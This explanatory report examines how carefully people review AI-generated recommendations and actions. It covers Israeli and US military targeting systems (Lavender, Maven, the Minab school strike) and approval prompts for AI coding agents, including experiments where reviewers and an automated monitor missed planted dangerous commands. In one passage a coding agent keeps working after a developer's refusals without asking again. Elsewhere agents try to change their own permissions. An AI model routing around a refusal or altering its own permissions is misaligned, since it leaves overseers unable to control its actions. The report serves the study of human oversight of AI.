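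*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment with 62 US military cadets. For three months, 41 of them worked with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share who changed was 49 percent with the robot and 48 percent with the human. When the assistant next gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

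The cadets therefore gave the robot's advice about as much weight as a person's, which suggests that they were responding to advice in general. Some might also have changed their answers just because the researchers asked the same question three times. The experiment couldn't rule this out because every group received advice.

These experiments measure automation bias or, in the cadets' case, a broader willingness to take advice. They don't measure approval fatigue, because Holbrook's twelve rounds and the cadets' three judgements are too few to show attention wearing down. Even at the faster rate of decline in the app-store experiment, twelve warnings would have lowered refusals by only about four percentage points. To test for a similar decline in strike approvals, researchers would have to give each officer hundreds of simulated requests, including a few with wrong targets, and compare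 how often officers caught the errors early and late in the series.

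## How carefully did people check AI-suggested targets in Gaza and Iran?

Nobody has published an experiment of that kind on the officers who approved strikes in Gaza and Iran, where militaries used AI to suggest thousands of targets. The evidence consists of interviews with anonymous officers, official statements and counts of targets. It isn't enough to calculate what share of errors the officers caught, but it gives some idea of what they had to check and how much time they had.

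### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 two Israeli sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed Lavender, a system that helped the Israeli army choose people to kill. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects with little human oversight. His account relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. At its peak the system had marked 37,000 people, according to Utrecht University. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people marked so that the army could strike them in their homes, and a third, "the Gospel", suggested buildings to bomb.

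An officer had to authorise each bombing, which makes this approval by consent. But early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer quoted in Longreads (2024) said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man.

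Officers also seem to have checked targets less over time. According to Common Dreams, officers did checks at first, but an officer known as B. said that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds". +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up from later that month, adds that many officers came to confirm only that the target was male, even though they knew that Lavender, by its own loose criteria, misidentified people in about 10 percent of cases.

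If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. An officer who only confirmed the target's sex would have caught hardly any of these mistakes, however attentive they were, because a man whom Lavender had wrongly linked to Hamas would pass the check.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken more than 6,000 hours. Twenty seconds is hardly enough to judge whether a stranger belongs to an armed group, though it may be enough to read a command that a programming agent wants to run.

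### The checks the Israeli military describes

The Israeli military rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* quotes its reply to the Guardian, which described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say Lavender's output is only a preliminary step. Legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says they sometimes reject a target and send it back.

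Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the two accounts are mostly compatible. In his view, the military describes how the tools and procedures should work, while the officers describe what people did with them in the first weeks of the war. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

The Israeli air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the bombing, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at any one time, and finds it implausible that so few people could have reviewed targets diligently at that rate.

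His figures don't establish this. If ten lawyers shared 36 targets an hour, they would have nearly 17 minutes for each, fifty times as long as the officers' 20 seconds. Elliott acknowledges that the military had probably validated some of the sites before the war. A former military lawyer who replied to the article objected that not every target requires a lawyer's review, and that scholars should treat reports from unnamed sources with extreme caution. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, and that many of the first week's targets were therefore probably not urgent enough to justify a shortened check.

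The accounts may also describe different stages. An officer could have spent 20 seconds on a name that a lawyer later studied for a quarter of an hour. The lawyer's review could catch the officer's mistakes only if it covered the underlying intelligence and not just the officer's approval. The rejected targets Mimran mentions suggest that some real review took place, but he does not say how many there were or why they were rejected, so it is impossible to tell how many errors got through.

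The officers' testimony is fairly strong evidence about their own stage of the process, because what they admitted reflects badly on them and the military has not contradicted the detail. It is weaker evidence about the later stages, which they may never have seen.

### Why permission explains more than habit

In B.'s account, officers checked targets at first and later hardly checked at all. This resembles approval fatigue, and habituation may have played a part, but the army's permission to check so little explains more. An officer who confirmed that a target was male and then approved the strike had done everything the procedure required. A rested officer with a redesigned screen could have followed the same procedure with the same result. To isolate habituation, a researcher would need officers whose checks grew shorter while their instructions stayed the same.

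The officers' knowledge is also evidence against habit as the main cause. Unlike people who click by reflex, they could estimate the error rate and list the checks they had skipped. Errors were also common enough that the officers still expected them, since they believed one name in ten was wrong.

Herley's cost-benefit argument doesn't easily excuse such short checks either. With a one-in-ten chance of error and a life at stake, a check deserves far more than 20 seconds unless whoever sets the procedure gives little weight to a wrongful death. +972 Magazine reports that commanders had lowered the criteria for deciding whom the army could kill in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept in a strike, in some cases to hundreds for one senior target. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told the magazine that how an army uses such systems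 depends on "human decisions".

Workload is harder to separate from orders. According to +972 Magazine, the tools could generate more targets in a day than people could produce in a year. A long queue leaves officers little time for each name, even if nobody tells them to hurry. The military's public statements about producing targets on a large scale are evidence of pressure for volume, but neither +972's follow-up nor Elliott describes a fixed quota for each officer. If there was one, an officer who wanted to check more carefully would have needed permission to miss it.

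### From a yellow box to a strike order

The United States relied on a different system in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video and many other sources on a single map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, sets out the path from detection to strike:

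1. Computer-vision models find a possible target in satellite or drone video and mark it with a yellow box.
2. A human analyst reviews the label.
3. A user selects the target and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, which the software can rank by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

People therefore approve at least twice, once when they validate the label and again when they order the strike. The same work used to involve eight or nine systems. Using fewer systems reduces delays, but those delays may have given people a chance to notice mistakes.

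Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, though accounts of its role differ. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. If the Air Force Times account is right, the same system gives the approver both a recommendation and the reasons to accept it. Reading those reasons would feel like checking the target but would add no independent evidence.

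CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is mostly about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the project behind Maven, gives the best argument that it could also make decisions more careful. He recalls that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it.

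Automating information gathering saves time, which commanders can use for analysis or for striking more targets. US forces evidently used much of it to hit more targets. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, they struck more than 1,000, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven.

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) argues that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He cites a 2019 raid in Syria in which the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. The software may have been right that there was a vehicle, but the commander still had to decide quickly, in the middle of a raid, whether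 the people inside were enemies.

American officials have repeatedly stressed that humans approve targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. In April he told a briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Both statements could be true however long an officer spent on each decision.

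### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, Joint Base San Antonio reported. That averages 342 a day, or roughly one every four minutes. The pace was faster in the first 13 days, when US forces struck about 6,000 targets, or roughly 460 a day, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026). It slowed to about 220 a day over the last nine days, based on the rounded totals in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

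The table shows how much the review time per target depends on the number of reviewers, assuming each spends a full 12-hour shift on nothing else. Each target would have got four minutes of review only if one person had checked every target in turn, around the clock.

| Reviewers | Staff time per target, average day (342 targets) | Staff time per target, first day (1,000 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 43 seconds |
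| 20 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 200 | 7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 2,000 | 70 hours | 24 hours |

The military has not said how many people reviewed targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Maven had passed 100,000 users by September, but most of them presumably never approve a strike, so that figure doesn't show how many reviewers there were. One approval might also cover several targets, or several people might have to approve the same one.

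The calculation also leaves out work done before the war. Planners can study a fixed site such as a naval base for years, so an officer who approves a strike on it in a minute may be relying on many hours of earlier analysis. But according to LatestLY, more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning they emerged during the fighting and US forces attacked them immediately. For those, the time between detection and strike mattered much more, but it can't be worked out from the daily totals either.

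*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who believes the time for review was "exceedingly small". The article doesn't say how long reviews took. Feldstein may be right, but the strike totals aren't enough to confirm it. The war's worst known targeting error also shows that plenty of staff time wouldn't guarantee a good decision.

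### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. In a July letter, a group of senators cited reports of at least 175 deaths (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), and Iranian state media reported 182. A preliminary military inquiry found that the United States was responsible, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so there is no official public finding on how carefully anyone reviewed the target. Most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

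US records listed the school building as part of an Iranian naval base. In 2019, years before the war, an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. In a letter, Senator Kaine's office likewise complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

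If each reviewer compared the target only with the existing record, those reviews were no more useful than the barcode scan that confirmed 39 pills for Pablo Garcia. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and that public information also showed a school there. But a reviewer who saw only the old record would have had little reason to doubt the target, so even a perfectly attentive officer might have approved the strike.

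Later reporting casts more doubt on the people who approved the Minab school strike. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes senior commanders bypassing database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said they did it for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts that repeatedly warned users to verify old intelligence again.

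This is consistent with the story of the analyst's lost note, which was about changes at one particular site and apparently never reached the commanders. The commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old. Those warnings didn't mention a school, but they were a reason to look again, and a new satellite image might have been enough to save the children.

Time pressure fits the reports better than habit, although that explanation comes from CNN's sources and not from the commanders. "Expediency" describes a deliberate choice, and a commander who had stopped noticing the warnings would not have needed a reason to bypass them. If much of the database was out of date, commanders might have seen the same warning so often that they dismissed it as automatically as doctors dismiss drug alerts, but nobody has reported how many such warnings each commander saw.

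Another safeguard may have failed. Under US doctrine, commanders can request "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Commanders had more time to prepare the opening strikes than the dynamic ones that followed, so skipping the check would be harder to excuse.

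Understaffing could also have contributed to the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. Neither shortage has a proven connection to this strike. If either did contribute, the remedy would be more staff rather than more noticeable warnings.

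The role of AI is uncertain. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Just Security reported that the inquiry was examining human failure, an AI-assisted targeting system, or a combination of the two. O'Connor mentions media reports of an over-reliance on AI. The mistake in the database was years older than the war, so the school could have ended up on a target list without Maven. But Maven helped commanders strike 1,000 targets in a day, and choosing more targets meant that someone had to recheck more old records.

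Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Within a week of Minab, the military had completed two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. But by early July it had not begun the third stage, a full review of the intelligence, Cohen reports. Central Command had also given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews.

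A US official, however, told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official blamed the later delay on the number of failures involved, some of which went back years. Meanwhile, according to CNN's sources, commanders were still launching strikes on Iran without lessons from the interviews that could have helped them avoid another mistake.

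## How well do people review the actions of AI agents?

We have better evidence of how carefully people review the actions of coding agents than of how carefully they reviewed the strikes in Gaza and Iran. The software can log every answer to every prompt, and researchers can include a dangerous command among harmless ones without putting anyone at risk.

### What a permission prompt contains

If a developer asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a failing test, it would stop for approval before running the tests, before editing the file, and before rerunning the tests. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that over one week of interactive command-line sessions, Kiro asked permission before 15.8 percent of its tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes. An Amazon employee who had Kiro set up a new workspace counted 15 requests, for things as basic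 as listing the files in a folder.

How often prompts appear depends on the tool and the task. OpenAI describes its agent Codex having to stop every few minutes, while a developer in one interview study complained of having to click every ten seconds. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, people who turn the prompts off do so to avoid hundreds per session. Reading 200 prompts for twenty seconds each would take more than an hour.

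Most of these prompts give the user little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, found that the typical prompt in commercial agents is a raw command on a single line. Agents use more informative displays for other requests. A proposed file edit may come with a preview that marks the changed lines, and some agents describe a whole plan in words and ask the user to approve it.

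Reviewers also can't always tell from a command what it will do. The routine-looking line "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file setup.py contains, and the prompt doesn't display that code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of 290 incident reports partly to uninformative prompts of this kind. By Herley's cost-benefit argument, reading such a prompt is hardly worth even a few seconds, because it has almost no chance of exposing the harm. Some of the approvals that look like fatigue in the logs may therefore come from people who read the prompt, couldn't tell what the command would do, and wanted to get on with their work. OpenAI likewise attributes uninformed approvals to a lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both.

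### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Users of Claude Code accepted 93 percent of its permission prompts when Anthropic first published a figure, and 97 percent by August 2026. Kiro's users accepted 97.1 percent. Kiro requested approval for only one action in six, so its users refused fewer than one in 200 of all its attempted actions.

The share of requests that Claude Code users refused fell from 7 percent to 3 percent between the two reports. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have grown less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Some users set rules that stop the agent from asking about commands they always accept, or turn the prompts off altogether. Both habits remove easy approvals from the count, which by itself should have lowered the approval rate.

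The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise requests other than commands more closely. The figure does show that users don't approve everything. But a plan is longer than a command, is written in plain language, arrives before any work has begun, and contains many details a user might dislike. Someone who read everything with equal care would probably still reject a larger share of plans than commands. To compare the two fairly, Anthropic would have to know how many of each should have been rejected.

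Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting it, which the refusal rate doesn't measure. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5 percent of work steps and experienced users in about 9 percent, even though experienced users more often let it run without prompts. Some of them had apparently moved from approving each step to stepping in when needed.

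### One dangerous command per tester

In an experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic directly tested whether people detect dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer, software that can decide on Claude Code's requests in place of the user, on the same commands.

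The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

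Adding the testers' refusals to the automated reviewer's blocks would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5 percent of those it let through. The commands it missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

The testers refused about 17 percent of prompts early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more. The automated reviewer's refusal rate didn't change with session length.

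Even if approval fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those who met the command early, the overall detection rate would have risen only from 13.6 to 17 percent. The students in the app-store experiment started at 87 percent, but they knew exactly which permissions to refuse, whereas nobody had told the testers to look out for anything. That difference in instructions seems to explain the testers' low starting point better than fatigue does, though the two tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

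The decline is less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 percent and the 5 percent come from different people. If the study's software chose the moment at random, the two groups should have differed only in how many prompts they had seen, but Anthropic says only that the command came partway through the session. People who click quickly get through more prompts, and if they were overrepresented in the late group, that group may have been careless from the first prompt. Chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the groups, but even if only 100 testers had reached 50 prompts, chance would very rarely produce five refusals when 17 were expected. A better design would plant several dangerous commands at random positions in each session and compare each person's responses as the session went on.

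The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. The files belonged to the study, so testers might reasonably have decided that a destructive command in a throwaway environment wasn't worth objecting to. Volunteers in search experiments found more of the rare targets when more depended on finding them, and developers working on their own code would probably also do better than 13.6 percent, but they would need about six and a half times that rate to match the automated reviewer. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

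Anthropic also had a reason to want people to do badly, because it published the result in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or say who chose them. If they came from the categories the automated reviewer is designed to block, its 89 percent score overstates its ability, but the testers' score would still be valid. More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the automated reviewer refused harmless commands in this test. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught about as many dangerous commands as the average tester. Ordinary users refuse only 3 percent of prompts, so the testers could probably tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent, but confirming this would require knowing how often they refused harmless ones.

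Willison, who has no stake in the product, found the main result easy to believe. He accepted that the automated reviewer does better than people who click "OK" every few steps, but noted that it still let through 11 percent of the commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resistance to attackers. Outside researchers don't appear to have repeated the experiment. I put more weight on the low overall figure than on the drop from 17 percent to 5.

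### A simulated day with seven unwanted actions

The closest outside comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people with no background in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant tried to take, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

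One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 60 percent of the unwanted actions and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones, so they could tell the two apart. The unwanted action approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed and many people would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68 percent of the unwanted actions.

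That is more than four times the detection rate of Anthropic's testers, and several differences could explain the gap. Unwanted actions made up 39 percent of the total, so participants had good reason to expect them. The whole study took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money, whereas a coding agent might show one line of code. Before the simulation, participants had also answered questions about which actions of this kind they would want an assistant to take, which may have made them more alert. Yan didn't vary these conditions separately, so the study can't show how much each one helped.

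Yan's results also give little evidence that fewer prompts alone lead to better decisions. A second group, of 44 people, saw only ten prompts, seven of them for unwanted actions, because a model had already approved eight of the necessary actions. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for the people who saw all 18, but blocked a slightly smaller share of the unwanted actions, 54 percent. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the second group may have assumed that the software had dealt with anything suspicious.

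### Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

Developers also approve the code that agents write. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, an agent or a person proposes a change as a "pull request", and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just leave comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months, mostly in 2025. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

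| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest didn't change. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second.

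Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good and sensibly trusted it more. They may have had a growing backlog, which delayed their reviews and pushed them towards approval. Or they may have habituated, inspecting each change less because earlier ones had caused no trouble. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most were also those whose comments fell most. They argue that reviewers who had merely gained trust would have approved more often but inspected just as closely.

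This argument is weaker than it sounds. Comments mostly record what a reviewer wants changed, so a reviewer who finds less to object to will leave fewer of them, however closely they read. Approvals and comments would therefore move in opposite directions under all three explanations. The longer delays don't settle the matter either, because they include the time a pull request spent waiting, and nobody measured how long anyone spent reading.

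In January 2025, reviewers in these projects approved 30.7 percent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 percent of those written by people. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the rate for agents' code was about ten points higher. So the reviewers had not become lenient in general. But the higher rate for agents could reflect earned trust, unearned trust, or a change in the mix of work. If developers began to give routine fixes to agents and keep difficult changes for themselves, approval rates would rise for agents' code and fall for human-written code without any change in how people reviewed.

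Better agents could also explain this pattern, since their makers updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues respond that approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, whereas improvements to an agent should reach everyone at the same time. They also found that the pull requests had not become smaller. Both findings are some evidence against better agents as the explanation, but experience and the date are hard to separate because they increase together for any one reviewer. Experience may also improve the code itself, because people who work with an agent for months learn which tasks to give it and how to describe them.

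The study did not measure the code's quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether reviewers became careless or adjusted correctly to better code. It would have needed to check whether approved changes caused more bugs towards the end of the period, which would indicate carelessness, or whether the number of bugs stayed the same while approvals rose.

### Checking the wrong thing

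*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which 36 people who could program in Python worked through six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the researchers had planted and the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

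Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the misses came from people who simply accepted the code, but often the checks couldn't have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the example in the instructions nor testing a cancelled charge exposed this. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the balance wasn't zero. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

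Participants rarely suspected that they had missed anything. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures that had a rating. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

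Suspicion of an agent may fade quickly. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one in which the agent's code had openly failed the checks, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a single task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in that second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, one success may be enough to restore a developer's trust, long before they have seen enough prompts to become habituated.

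### What developers say they check

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, and a survey of another 115 based on those interviews. The 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions could choose more than one description of their habits. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. Some said they look for one thing, such as the file name (32 percent) or the command or title (25 percent).

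Respondents say they check more carefully when the risk is higher. Seventy-seven percent do so when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent do so when a request is unexpected, which is when Norman thought confirmations worked. Sixty-two percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent would never let it act with full administrator powers.

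Interviewees also described how they stopped reading requests. One developer had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that after a while "I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver work, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned to test the result afterwards. Some relaxed because the agent was working in an isolated environment where it could do little damage, or because it had performed well several times in a row. Sometimes the same person described a combination of habituation, time pressure and a reasonable judgement that little could go wrong. A third of the survey's respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time.

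Testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands, which is hard to reconcile with the 77 percent of survey respondents who say they check risky requests more carefully. The two groups were different, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. But the survey answers could also be sincere. Developers can give a deletion extra attention only if they recognize it as one, and they have only a glance at a line of code to do so. The study's volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and online forums, may also care more about permissions than most.

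A refusal may not stop what the developer objected to, either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while looking for a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. An agent should look for another route if the developer objected only to a particular command, but not if they objected to the whole idea, and the prompt offers no way to say which they meant.

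Developers who carefully review the code that AI agents write don't seem to be more careful when approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type without a close look. The share for individual types ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully review most or all agent-written code, 61 percent said they often approve at least one type without a close look, not reliably different from the 67 percent among everyone else. One possible reason is that code stays in the project, where colleagues will see it and may hold the developer responsible, while a command runs once and often leaves no trace in the finished work.

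Developers who inspect line-by-line previews of code changes were a partial exception. They were less likely to carelessly approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a preview gives people something concrete to check. It is equally possible that people who tend to read previews also tend to read prompts.

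Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many prompts they click through. Perhaps the better-informed developers were just more honest about their habits. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

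## Why do users switch to automatic approval, and is it safer?

Developers tired of permission prompts can approve them without reading them, or go further and tell the agent to stop asking. Windows users had a similar option nearly twenty years ago, and Microsoft published a good deal about how they responded.

### The precedent of Windows Vista

Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC). Before a program could make a system-level change, such as installing software or turning off the firewall, UAC dimmed the screen and prompted the user to approve. Ben Fathi, then the Microsoft vice president in charge of developing the core of Windows, published the company's figures in *User Account Control* in 2008. They counted a session as the time from logon to logoff, or a day at most. In Vista's first months, users saw at least one prompt in half of their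 sessions. After the first major update, that share fell to a third.

Home users with administrator rights approved 89 percent of the prompts before that update and 91 percent after it, so fewer prompts did not lead them to refuse more often. In a laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi was concerned that people were "responding out of habit". But when Microsoft tested redesigned boxes with clearer explanations, 83 percent could give the details. Much of the original failure may therefore have come from obscure wording, although a new design also attracts attention because it is new.

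Vista let users turn UAC fully on or fully off, and some expert users turned it off. Some shops also sold computers with UAC already disabled, a practice that Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* calls "shameful". Their customers lost the prompts without choosing to.

UAC changed how companies wrote software. The number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 in the first months to 168,149 in August 2008, as companies rewrote programs that had demanded administrator rights without needing them. Böhme and Grossklags describe designers who are almost unaffected by the needless prompts they create, but here the annoyance evidently put some pressure on the companies responsible.

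Windows 7 replaced the on/off setting for approval prompts with four levels. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes the new default, which still asked when a program tried to change the system but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft had tested this default on half of a group of ordinary users while the other half kept Vista's rule of always asking. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in one session in 24 under the new default and one in 6.7 under the old rule. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reports no meaningful difference between the groups in how often malicious software got onto their computers.

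This is weaker evidence for dropping prompts than it sounds. Both groups still had to approve new software, which is where DeVaan thought UAC helped most, so the trial tested only the prompts that Microsoft had removed. He doesn't give the group sizes, and infections are rare enough that a small trial could easily miss a difference. Microsoft's distinction is also of little use for AI agents, because almost everything an agent does is a program's action rather than the user's own.

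Early testers of Windows 7 objected that other software could lower the prompt level without the user knowing. Microsoft at first defended the design but soon gave way, announcing in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* that changing the level would itself need confirmation. Claude Code's default rules similarly block the agent's attempts to change its own permissions.

Microsoft has since built a stricter option for Windows 11, *Administrator protection*, which requires users to authorise every administrative task with their face, fingerprint or PIN. The company began rolling it out in August 2026, according to its *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026), but left it off by default.

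### From "don't ask again" to no questions at all

Users of coding agents usually have more than two settings to choose from, and can give up the prompts a few at a time:

| Blanket approval | What goes ahead without a prompt | Published figures on use |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't ask again" | Later commands of the same kind | 62% of Claude Code users had chosen this for shell commands or used bypass mode |
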